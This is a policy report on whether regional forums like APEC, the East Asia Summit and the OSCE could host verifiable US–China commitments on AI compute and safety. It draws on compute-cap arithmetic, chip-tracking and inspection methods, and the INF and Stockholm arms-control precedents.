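# Regional multilateral forums as venues for AI governance commitments between great powers

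## Regional forums, great powers and AI commitments

A regional forum is a standing body or negotiating process whose membership or mandate is defined by region. Some include rival great powers, meaning states whose military and economic reach extends beyond their own region. In this report, these are chiefly the United States and China, and in some cases Russia. Governments have used regional forums for decades to bargain over troop movements, nuclear weapons and conduct at sea. Whether they could also use them to make promises about artificial intelligence is a newer question, and the diplomacy of November 2026 shows why it is awkward.

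The East Asia Summit met in Manila on 17 November. Its 19 member countries include the United States, China and Russia, according to Daily Tribune's *Marcos Urges East Asia to Unite for Regional Stability Amid Geopolitical Tensions* (2026). Jiji Press' *Philippine Calls for Stronger Cooperation at East Asia Summit* reports that all three sent representatives but their presidents did not attend. Two days later the presidents were in Shenzhen for the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 Pacific Rim economies. There Donald Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026).

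The United States and China reached their specific agreements on AI that autumn bilaterally, without APEC's other members. In September they set up a dialogue on AI (the American text uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for the technology) and a channel for AI incidents; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. The day after the APEC summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The two leaders had met for an hour on the summit's sidelines, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

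It is unclear whether a regional forum could host commitments on AI safety, or on compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models), that each power can check. It is also unclear whether it would help if the powers treated the arrangement as regional rather than global. In November, two governments had several regional forums available and used none of them for their dealings on AI. That is consistent with a pessimistic answer, but also with hardly anyone having tried. Older agreements on other technologies are the nearest thing to evidence.

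### Kinds of forum, and the UN Charter

Bodies called "regional" differ a great deal. A treaty organisation, such as the Council of Europe or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, has a founding treaty that gives it a legal existence and usually a secretariat (a permanent staff). The staff's work can range from arranging meetings to inspecting sites, and a body's status as a treaty organisation is a poor guide to what its staff does.

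Consultative forums, such as the ASEAN Regional Forum, exist for discussion. Since 1994, that forum has brought together the foreign ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and of outside powers, and it usually produces a statement. Summit processes are similar, but they bring together leaders, and the year's host shapes much of the agenda. The East Asia Summit, which began in 2005 with 16 countries, is a summit process. APEC is also one in practice, although it has a small secretariat in Singapore.

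Finally, governments can convene ad hoc negotiations to produce a single text, as ASEAN and China have been doing for a code of conduct in the South China Sea. They expected to finish in November 2026, but the Daily Tribune reports that they had settled only 80 percent of a provisional text by then.

Real bodies shift between these types. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) grew out of an ad hoc negotiation in the 1970s and still has no founding treaty, yet it has 57 participating states, a secretariat and field missions. Most of the forums decide by consensus, meaning a decision passes only if no member objects. A great power therefore risks little by joining, which helps explain why rivals join the same forums. The consensus rule also helps explain why the texts these forums produce often have little substance.

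Chapter VIII of the UN Charter sets the legal framework for regional bodies, though the Charter does not define a region. Article 52 permits regional arrangements to deal with peace and security matters that are "appropriate for regional action", provided they respect the UN's purposes and principles. Under the same article, members should try to settle local disputes through these arrangements before going to the Security Council. Article 53 allows the Council to use regional bodies for enforcement and forbids them to take enforcement action without its authorisation. Article 54 requires them to keep the Council informed.

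A regional forum does not need the Security Council's permission for an agreement in which states let each other's inspectors into their data centres, because every state has consented and nobody is enforcing anything. Punishing a breach is harder. Military enforcement would need approval from the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each hold a veto. Lawyers disagree about whether economic sanctions count as enforcement, and regional bodies have often imposed them without asking the Council. The realistic penalty for a great power that breaks its commitment is therefore that the other side stops keeping its own, which works only if the other side finds out about the breach.

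### From a hotline to an inspected cap

Commitments vary in how much they require of countries. The least demanding is the confidence-building measure (CBM), a step such as notification, observation or a contact list that makes conduct more predictable without limiting capabilities. The US–China incident channel, which requires neither country to give up chips, is a CBM. According to Bessent, as reported in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, its purpose is to let each side alert the other to serious incidents.

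A political commitment is a public promise by states about their conduct that is not legally binding. The understanding on military AI barely qualifies. According to Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the two leaders accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is broader and vaguer. Without a shared text, it is hard to know what would count as a "major" operation or as involvement, and so what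 would breach the agreement.

A treaty limit is a legal obligation to stay below a set threshold. The United States and China have no such limit on AI, but a hypothetical treaty might bar both from training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Such a treaty could exist without any means of checking compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

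A verified limit is the same cap with a way for each party to check that the other is keeping to it, rather than relying on trust. For AI, inspectors might visit declared data centres and compare the chips and records they find there with what the owner reported. The two powers have no such arrangement.

Legal force and verification are separate, though this ladder combines them. In 1986, European states and the superpowers agreed to compulsory inspections of military exercises in a document not backed by a treaty. A regional forum that cannot make law could therefore still reach the top rung, or come close to it.

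### When is a promise regional?

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver's *Regions and Powers* (2003) gives the most developed account of what makes a security problem "regional". They argue that most threats travel more easily over short distances than long ones, so most states worry mainly about their neighbours, who worry about them in turn. Over time these fears become so entangled that nobody can sensibly analyse or solve one state's security problem apart from the others'. Buzan and Wæver call a group of states linked in this way a regional security complex.

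The strongest states are the exception because their power reaches across regions. They enter a complex from outside by aligning with its members, which the theory calls penetration. In the extreme case, called overlay, rivalry between outside powers suppresses the local pattern of security relations, as in Cold War Europe. Buzan and Wæver place China in the East Asian complex but treat the United States as an outside power acting on it, even though the United States has a seat in Asian forums.

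The theory also leaves governments some choice. A complex depends on what governments treat as a threat, which depends partly on how they choose to describe things. Similarly, an arrangement is regional if the parties see its effects as confined to one area, and systemic if it changes the balance between great powers everywhere. Two governments might, within limits, agree to see an arrangement as regional because that makes it easier to sign.

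There are decent reasons to think the United States would accept a regional commitment more readily than a global one. At Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. A government with that position could hardly sign a worldwide cap on compute. It might sign a narrower agreement covering the western Pacific, which third countries could not cite as a precedent elsewhere and which would open fewer sites to foreigners. This is an argument from incentives, though, and Trump's opposition to "anything to control or stifle" AI would rule out a regional cap too.

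*Benchmark I*, by Afina and Mannsperger, summarises states' positions at a March 2025 conference held by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). China argued for universal AI governance and attributed much of the mistrust between the great powers to export controls, which it sees as containment. Those controls apply to chips wherever they go, so China might see little point in a regional agreement that left them unchanged.

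The larger difficulty is physical, because a developer facing a cap on AI training in one region could rent computing power in the next, and the owner of a finished model can copy the file anywhere. Tanks withdrawn from a border zone, by contrast, have to be driven back before they can be used there. US limits on China's access to advanced AI chips had the same kind of gap. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened those limits, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, The Straits Times reports. Experts cited by WFTV say the step closed a loophole that had opened billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China.

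The premise that threats fade with distance fits trained models poorly. It fits data centres better, since they are large fixed buildings with heavy power lines, and it also better fits AI systems that act in a particular place, such as one steering an unmanned boat. This suggests that regional commitments may suit the places where militaries deploy AI but do much less about how companies train it, unless the region includes both powers' home territory. APEC's membership covers both, along with the chipmaking economies of Taiwan and South Korea. But a compute agreement covering all these economies would in effect be systemic, and neither power would probably see it as a local matter.

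### What states have asked for

Some states other than the United States and China have told UNIDIR what they want from regional meetings on AI. They did so at five regional consultations held before the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in February 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits in 2023, held the consultations with Spain, and UNIDIR facilitated them. The consultations took place in Seoul in May 2025, in Geneva and Islamabad in June, in Nairobi in August and in New York in December. Afina (2026), who attended all five, gives the facilitator's account in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*.

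Participants agreed on more than they had in 2024, according to Afina. Across regions, they raised compliance with international law, the spread of AI-enabled weapons to non-state armed groups, and escalation between nuclear-armed states. They asked for guidance and tools for turning principles into procedures, structured dealings with the companies that build the systems, help for states short of expertise and infrastructure, and neutral, independent channels for building trust. None of the four headline conclusions includes a cap on capabilities or a right to inspect. Many states also preferred UN processes for deliberations between governments, so participants may regard even a well-liked regional meeting as preparation for UN talks in New York or Geneva.

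Asian governments had given a similar answer a year earlier. Afina and Mannsperger record that Singapore, which co-hosted consultations in February 2024, found that states in the region put building national capacity first and pursued regional forums alongside it. The ASEAN defence ministers' joint statement of February 2025 fits these priorities. It commits members to exchange information and share best practices on defence AI, which makes it a confidence-building measure.

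These consultations are weak evidence about great-power bargains. They covered the responsible use of military AI, which only partly overlaps with the training of the most capable models. The format also kept the main rivals apart, because the United States joined the session for Europe and North America while the Asia-Pacific states had their own in Seoul. Participating states also steer the agenda towards regional problems. The Latin American and Caribbean session, for example, widened its scope to law enforcement, border security and organised crime. If a forum focuses on its smaller members' concerns, little of its agenda may be left for the compute of two outside powers.

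### Four questions for each case

The United States and China can both belong to a regional forum without their senior officials meeting there. When the ASEAN defence ministers met their counterparts from outside powers in October 2026, China sent the defence attaché from its Manila embassy, its lowest level of representation since those meetings began in 2010, according to *Hegseth pushes US-ASEAN defense framework as China scales back at talks* (2026). Associated Press' *Southeast Asian leaders open annual summit* reported beforehand that China's premier, Li Qiang, was due to leave Manila in November before Trump arrived.

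Rival powers find it much easier to agree on restraining others than on limiting their own capabilities. Jiji Press reports that the 2026 East Asia Summit produced a joint statement on online fraud by groups based in Southeast Asia, but cooperating against fraudsters doesn't require any great power to give up ships or chips. Many regional agreements that look impressive restrain smaller members or third parties, while the great powers endorse them from outside. An AI agreement of this type might keep large training runs out of Southeast Asia without restricting those in Texas or Guizhou.

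An agreement's area of application is the territory where its limits and inspections apply, and it need not include every member's territory. A great power can belong to a forum and sign its agreement while keeping its own homeland outside that area. Everyone may accept this in an agreement on troops near a frontier, but it could make an agreement on compute meaningless, because the work can easily be moved elsewhere.

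The other party may check compliance with a commitment, using its own inspectors or satellites. The forum's secretariat may do so if its staff have the skills and the right of entry, or the forum may borrow a separate agency. Often nobody checks. A limit on AI training needs a checker, unlike a hotline, where each side soon learns whether the other answers. Who could check such a limit depends on what evidence a training run leaves that outsiders can see.

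## What checking a commitment on AI would involve

A large training run leaves plenty of evidence, including thousands of specialised chips, cooling equipment, a high-capacity power line, and staff who know what the chips were doing. How much of this evidence another government needs to see depends on what the two sides have promised. They might agree to tell each other about serious AI incidents, to test models for dangerous abilities before release, or to keep training runs below a fixed size.

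A commitment to notify other governments of AI incidents seems the easiest to carry out, since a government only has to send a message, but it is hard to check. Silence may mean that nothing happened, that the government kept quiet, or that the company never told its government. To show a breach, the other side needs evidence that a serious incident took place and that the government knew about it. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow had announced the accident, and within five months governments had adopted a convention on early notification. Unlike fallout, an AI system that escapes its controls inside a company's own network may leave no trace abroad. Compliance is therefore probably checkable when an incident has foreign victims, and nearly impossible to check otherwise.

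*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives an example of a safety-testing rule. Developers would have to measure how far a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it widely. To check compliance, a government would need the test results and proof that the developer released the same model it tested. Otherwise a developer could submit a weaker version for testing, or retrain the model afterwards.

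Checking a commitment may partly involve testing models in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's secrets. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, already sells chips with a version of this. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected minimal versions of such testing to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They also point out that the science of testing models is young. Even an authentic test result may therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

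A rule about release suits a region in one respect, because it can apply where the users are. A group of states could demand test evidence for any model offered on their markets, wherever the developer trained it, much as they do with medicines. The rule would miss models that a developer uses only in-house and would be hard to apply to models that anyone can download.

### The arithmetic of a cap

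Suppose two powers ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that researchers use as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at full speed. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that. A run at the limit then takes:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

That is about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. An H100 alone draws 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If we assume that the rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring the total to 1.4 kilowatts a chip, the site would draw about 40 megawatts (MW). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses roughly 1 kilowatt a chip, which would make it 29 MW.

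A violator willing to take longer could use fewer chips and less power. With 5,000 chips, the same run takes 19 months and draws 7 MW. Lower-precision arithmetic also reduces the number of chips needed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, in which case fewer than 12,000 chips could finish the run in 100 days.

The level of the cap matters more than any of this. Koopmanschap and Barten compare published proposals whose bans start at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A 100-day run at 10^27 takes about 290,000 chips and 400 MW, which would be hard to hide. A run of the same length at 10^24 takes about 290 chips and 400 kW, and the equipment would fit in part of an ordinary commercial building.

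A fixed cap also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, about 3,200 chips drawing 4.5 MW could do what had previously taken 29,000 chips. Governments that wanted to keep the same capabilities out of reach would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would make violators harder to find.

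### Finding the chips

Checking would start with each state declaring its AI chips by site, type, quantity and serial number. This needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart judged that governments could set up a register in less than a year, although they knew of no central tracking of the millions of chips already in use.

A state can cheat by leaving a site off the list, so the other side would compare the list with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They think further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and the example run needs about 3% of those. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

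New chips are easier to track than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, so inspectors could count chips at a handful of plants.

States can search for undeclared sites by satellite without anyone's permission. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the best clue is the cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and has a row of cooling towers, which are very rare on buildings of that modest size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW detection limit is based on one open study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they don't publish their results.

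A violator could disguise a large site or split the work among smaller ones. Six buildings with fewer than 5,000 chips each would draw about 7 MW apiece. Training across distant sites is difficult because the chips must keep exchanging updates, but Scher and Thiergart expect the technique to improve. This is one reason they would track chips rather than rely on searching for secret buildings, which they thought might work above about 50,000 chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner is concealing them. These estimates disagree on whether a site with the 29,000 chips in the example would be found.

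Electricity records can also help identify data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. Utilities hold those records, so a foreign inspector needs their cooperation. A steady load of 40 MW could also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, and the United States has at least 137 mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. Power data can therefore narrow the search, but someone still has to visit each site to confirm what it is.

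On-site inspection is the most dependable check. Inspectors inside a facility can easily recognise racks of AI servers, match serial numbers against the register, and leave cameras to record any chips that come or go. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and visits alone cannot give continuous coverage. An owner could move chips between visits. The bigger weakness is that inspectors need to know which sites to visit, and the host has to let them in.

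### Knowing what the chips are doing

Even a complete count of chips doesn't reveal a banned training run, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. A fully declared site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days available in a year. If the banned run would take 8% of them, inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of the site's chip time to rule it out.

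Records of chip use are meant to let inspectors check what an operator has run. The operator logs every job, and inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs in a separate data centre to see whether the results match. But repeating a job requires the code and the model, which are among the owner's most valuable secrets. Both sides would have to trust that the separate data centre would not leak them. Baker and colleagues list building such a facility among the unsolved problems, and they also want tests that can detect code and data designed to fool the check.

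*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a newer method meant to keep more of the owner's data private. A recorder on the line between a data centre and the outside world would turn all traffic into time-stamped hashes, which are short digital fingerprints that can confirm a piece of data without containing it. The operator would later have to show that the declared jobs match the fingerprints. The method is still a proposal, and even if the jobs matched, someone would have to check that they were allowed.

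Scher and Thiergart see promise in the cruder method of restricting the cables between chips. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with connections between groups too slow for large-scale training but fast enough to send text to customers. Existing network equipment could do most of this, and inspectors would use cameras and visits to check that nobody changes the wiring. The restriction would hinder permitted services that send images or video, and a training method that needed less communication between chips could defeat it.

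Checks built into the hardware would require less access once they worked. One design estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer signals from servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart thought this would take two to four years to develop. The method's imprecision could suit a regional agreement, since it might show whether a chip is inside the region without revealing which building it is in. However, a state that extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine answer in the chip's place.

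Another design puts the chip and a small guard processor in a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record or restrict what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a simple version would take one to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit to existing chips. Each side would also have to be sure that the other had not built in a secret weakness. Some similar security features are already common in AI chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks until research advances substantially. A 2024 study estimated that strong versions of on-chip checks would take two to five years, and in November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that study.

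Relying on whistleblowers requires no new technology. A run on 29,000 chips involves builders, technicians, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A military project can make reports less likely by choosing its staff carefully and threatening them with prison if they talk.

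Two governments that wanted a verified cap next year could use registers, satellites, inspectors and informants, but they would lack most of the devices needed to check each other discreetly. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for missing technology. This would mean letting foreigners with cameras into data centres, which is technically easy but politically about as difficult as any measure in arms control.

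### The same run outside the region

Suppose the cap applies only within one region, and inspectors from both powers may enter every declared data centre there. A company based in the region installs its 29,000 chips just outside the boundary. The two powers' satellites also cover the rest of the world, so their intelligence services might notice the new 40 MW site, but they have no right to enter it, and it breaks no rule. The inspectors visit the declared sites, find every chip on the register and the records of use in order, and correctly report full compliance.

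Renting chips is even harder to detect, because the company doesn't need to own or move any. Its researchers can work from an office in the region and send instructions to someone else's data centre abroad. An inspector who visited the office would find some laptops, an internet connection and perhaps an invoice. The data centre's operator has the evidence about who used the chips, for how long and for what. When the training run ends, the company downloads the model as a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit line can carry in under five hours.

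Governments could make the commitment cover companies as well as territory, with each power agreeing to stop its own firms from training above the cap anywhere. A run above the cap abroad would then be a breach, but inspectors would still need the cloud provider's records to prove it. Some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would make cloud providers identify their customers. A firm could try to get around this by renting through a shell company, and a provider outside the region has no duty to answer regional inspectors.

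The powers might instead restrict where chips go and refuse to supply any country that does not admit inspectors. That could work while so few companies make the chips. But data centres in Southeast Asia or the Gulf would then have to admit inspectors because of an agreement about somewhere else, and an agreement that requires access to every large cluster in the world is arguably no longer regional.

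### The missiles left in Asia

American and Soviet negotiators ran into a similar problem in the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). The main Soviet weapon was the SS-20, a missile carried on a wheeled launcher, with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union kept most of its SS-20s within range of Western Europe and based others in Asia. From 1983 the United States deployed its own intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe.

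In January 1986 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed that both countries remove these missiles from Europe, which would have left the Soviet missiles in Asia outside the ban. In October he and Ronald Reagan met in Reykjavik and agreed on an outline. Neither side would keep any in Europe, but each could have 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones on US territory. This would have cut the Soviet total in Asia from about 500 warheads to 100, but eliminated the missiles only in Europe.

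Mobility was an obvious weakness. In a crisis, the Soviet army could have brought launchers back west by road or rail, and an SS-20 in western Siberia could reach parts of Europe without moving at all. (In 1990 it moved large quantities of conventional arms east of the Urals, beyond the reach of a treaty on forces in Europe.)

The remaining warheads also made verification harder. A hundred warheads would have allowed 33 SS-20s, along with trained crews, test flights and possibly a working production line. An inspector who found a missile in Siberia would have had to show that it exceeded the limit of 33. Under a worldwide ban, any missile found after the deadline for destroying them would prove a violation.

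Asian governments also objected. Japan had argued since 1983 that the West should not make Europe safer by leaving the missiles in Asia, and China, which was also within their range, called for equal reductions there. Meanwhile, the United States claimed the right to station its own 100 warheads in Alaska, within reach of the Soviet Far East. In a July 1987 interview with the Indonesian newspaper *Merdeka*, Gorbachev accepted a global zero and presented it as a response to Asian concerns. He was trying to improve Soviet relations in Asia, so the objections probably mattered, but their influence is hard to separate from that of verification and the threat of warheads in Alaska. The treaty he and Reagan signed in December banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 by mid-1991.

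The argument from mobility is stronger for chips than it was for missiles, because chips moved elsewhere can be used without being brought back. But the remedy for missiles, a worldwide ban, is harder to apply to chips. Two governments owned all the missiles and could give them up without closing any civilian businesses. Companies in many countries own AI chips and use them for ordinary services, so banning them worldwide is not a serious option. Even a global cap on training would leave millions of legal chips in use, so it would resemble the Reykjavik formula, which left a hundred warheads legal, more than the treaty that replaced it.

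The monitoring of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk may be a better comparison. The factory had assembled SS-20s, which the treaty banned, and still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much the same. American inspectors monitored its gates for 13 years. As Scher and colleagues describe the treaty's rules, inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not enter the plant. Equivalent monitoring of a data centre would measure its electricity use, heat and network traffic. Those measurements would give some clues about the work inside, but Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance would probably require cameras, inspectors or hardware checks within the building.

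It is also unclear which governments would object to a regional cap, as Japan and China did when the missiles left in Asia could hit them. A country that receives data centres displaced by a regional cap gets investment and tax revenue, so it may want to keep the gap in the agreement. Governments that fear the models themselves would have reason to object, but that fear has little to do with how close they are to the chips. The technical case for a global agreement could therefore be stronger than it was in 1987, and the political pressure for one weaker.

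A more hopeful reading of the INF talks is that agreement on Europe left only a small number of missiles elsewhere, which Gorbachev could give up nine months later. A regional deal on AI might likewise be a useful step toward a wider one. But no Europe-only INF treaty ever took effect, so the episode offers no evidence of how long one would have lasted with the loophole open.

### What the 2025 draft would ask of a secretariat

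In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every cognitive task. The institute regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, but their draft is still useful because it describes in unusual detail what an AI inspectorate would have to do.

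Any state could join, but the United States and China would run the arrangement. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit others. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general whom the council appoints, would do the daily work. Each council member could veto the body's decisions.

The draft's limits are far lower than the cap in the worked example. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and the use of more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing before training starts. Owners must keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. The tables that make Scher and colleagues confident about finding 10,000 chips also show that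 satellites are little use for finding clusters near the 16-chip limit, so the plan relies on sales records, domestic police powers and informants.

National intelligence would be central to verification. The technical body would have no spy service, and the United States and China would each verify compliance separately, using their own satellites and agents. The body would have to pass everything it learned to both countries unfiltered. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide activities from them, and to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Smaller members would depend heavily on what the two powers chose to share.

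The draft's rule for inspecting suspicious sites has a serious flaw, because the Executive Council must approve these "challenge inspections" by consensus. While the council has only two members, China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the provision is modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. A party would have some reason not to use its veto since, as Baker and colleagues note, governments could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate. Even so, letting a suspected party block an inspection reproduces the main weakness of consensus forums.

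A regional secretariat that took over the technical body's work would have to:

- keep a register of every cluster above the size limit, complete within 120 days of the agreement's start and updated every 90 days, and approve each transfer of chips on at least 14 days' notice;
- monitor chip production from the memory and logic plants to final installation, which would take it outside its own region unless Taiwan and South Korea were in it;
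- maintain continuous checks at every declared site, with sites close enough to an international airport for a team to arrive within 12 hours;
- review the code and data for monitored training runs without leaking them, and test the finished models;
- keep lists of inspectors whom both sides accept, get them into a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and be ready to do this up to 20 times a year in each country;
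- receive secrets from rival intelligence services and from informants, and protect the people who supplied them;
- revise the technical limits as AI changes, including emergency changes that the director-general can impose for 30 days.

Inspectorates for nuclear material in Europe and South America do some comparable work, but any comparison with AI would have to account for the conditions they work under. A forum whose staff arrange meetings could manage the register if it had a few engineers and good security, but it would have to become a different kind of organisation to do the rest of the work.

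Distance from the two powers' territory would not solve the problem either. Scher and colleagues insist on global membership because they expect that if the United States and China made a pact that nobody enforced elsewhere, the next developer would have time to catch up, probably within a couple of years. That estimate concerns a complete halt, and a more modest cap might tolerate some leakage. They also sketch an easier path to the full agreement, starting with joint declarations and leading to confidential yearly disclosures of data-centre locations and advance notice of large training runs. A regional forum could plausibly host those steps, as they require little more than a secure way to exchange documents.

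Tougher verification does not necessarily require a large secretariat. The INF Treaty had no secretariat to carry out inspections, and American and Soviet officials inspected each other's sites. An AI agreement could use the same approach, with the two powers supplying the inspectors while a forum kept the register and hosted discussions of disputes.

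## Arms control in the Helsinki process and the OSCE

In September 1986, fifteen months before it signed the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union agreed in the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE) to let foreign inspectors onto its territory. The CSCE, which became the OSCE in 1995, then had 35 members, including both superpowers, Liechtenstein and the Holy See. The Los Angeles Times article *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that Moscow had for the first time accepted automatic on-site inspection of conventional forces deep inside the country. This is probably the clearest case of rival great powers using a regional forum to make a commitment they could verify.

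### Thirteen years of talks

In 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed a European security treaty with the United States as an observer. NATO governments wanted the United States and Canada to be full partners and human rights to be on the agenda, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). A security conference opened in Helsinki in July 1973, and its members signed the Final Act two years later. The broad agenda gave the two sides something to trade, because the Soviet government wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders and Western governments wanted commitments on human rights.

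The military part of the Final Act was modest. States promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops and could choose to invite observers. On Soviet territory, this commitment applied only within 250 kilometres of the country's European borders, and no state had the right to verify another's compliance.

A follow-up meeting in Madrid agreed in 1983 that the next set of measures should be verifiable and should cover all of Europe as far as the Ural Mountains. Negotiations began in Stockholm in January 1984, and within a week NATO had proposed on-site inspection. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred declarations, and the two sides spent 18 months arguing over what the conference was for. Reagan and Gorbachev's meeting in Geneva in November 1985 helped the talks progress, but a substantial agreement did not look possible until late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union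 indicated that it would accept inspection. The deadline was 19 September, but the delegates stopped the conference clock and finished on the 22nd.

The forum kept a verification proposal under discussion for two and a half years, until the Soviet government changed its mind. It is hard to credit the forum with that change, since Gorbachev was reconsidering Soviet policy on inspection generally, but the negotiators had a detailed text ready when the policy shifted.

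### An inspection nobody could refuse

The Stockholm Document was politically binding but not a treaty. From January 1987, participating states had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, if the forces were organised as a division or at least two brigades. At 17,000 troops, they had to invite observers from every other participating state. An exercise with more than 40,000 troops could go ahead only if the state had listed it in the calendar it circulated the previous November, and one with more than 75,000 needed roughly two years' notice. The last two rules came close to limiting what armies could do, because a state could not hold a very large exercise at short notice without breaking its commitments.

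Any member that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. It had to give reasons, but a dispute about those reasons could not delay the visit. Under the U.S. Department of State text, the host had 24 hours to reply and 36 hours to admit the team. Up to four inspectors could spend 48 hours in the chosen area, on the ground, in the air or both. The inspecting state sent its report to every member. American officers carried out the first such inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

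All 35 states had to agree to this rule, but afterwards a single state could use it. This arrangement is better than the one in Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft on AI, in which a two-member council that includes the suspected party must approve a challenge inspection. A consensus forum can evidently adopt procedures that don't need consensus each time they are used. Another is the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism, which lets states send experts to investigate human rights abuses. Friesendorf and Kartsonaki (2025) note in *OSCE Insights* that states have used it several times against Russia.

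However, no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one a year from the same country. This amounted to at most six days of inspection a year for the whole European part of the Soviet Union. States had to rely mostly on satellites and intelligence services to monitor each other, and they sent inspectors where those sources had raised a suspicion.

The Stockholm Document also let the host state keep inspectors out of military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft. Inspectors could still check an exercise adequately with cameras, binoculars, dictaphones and maps, because 13,000 soldiers with tanks are outdoors and easy to recognize. The right that no state could refuse was essentially a right to observe open terrain. An inspector checking an AI training run would need to enter the building, which is the kind of access the document let states withhold.

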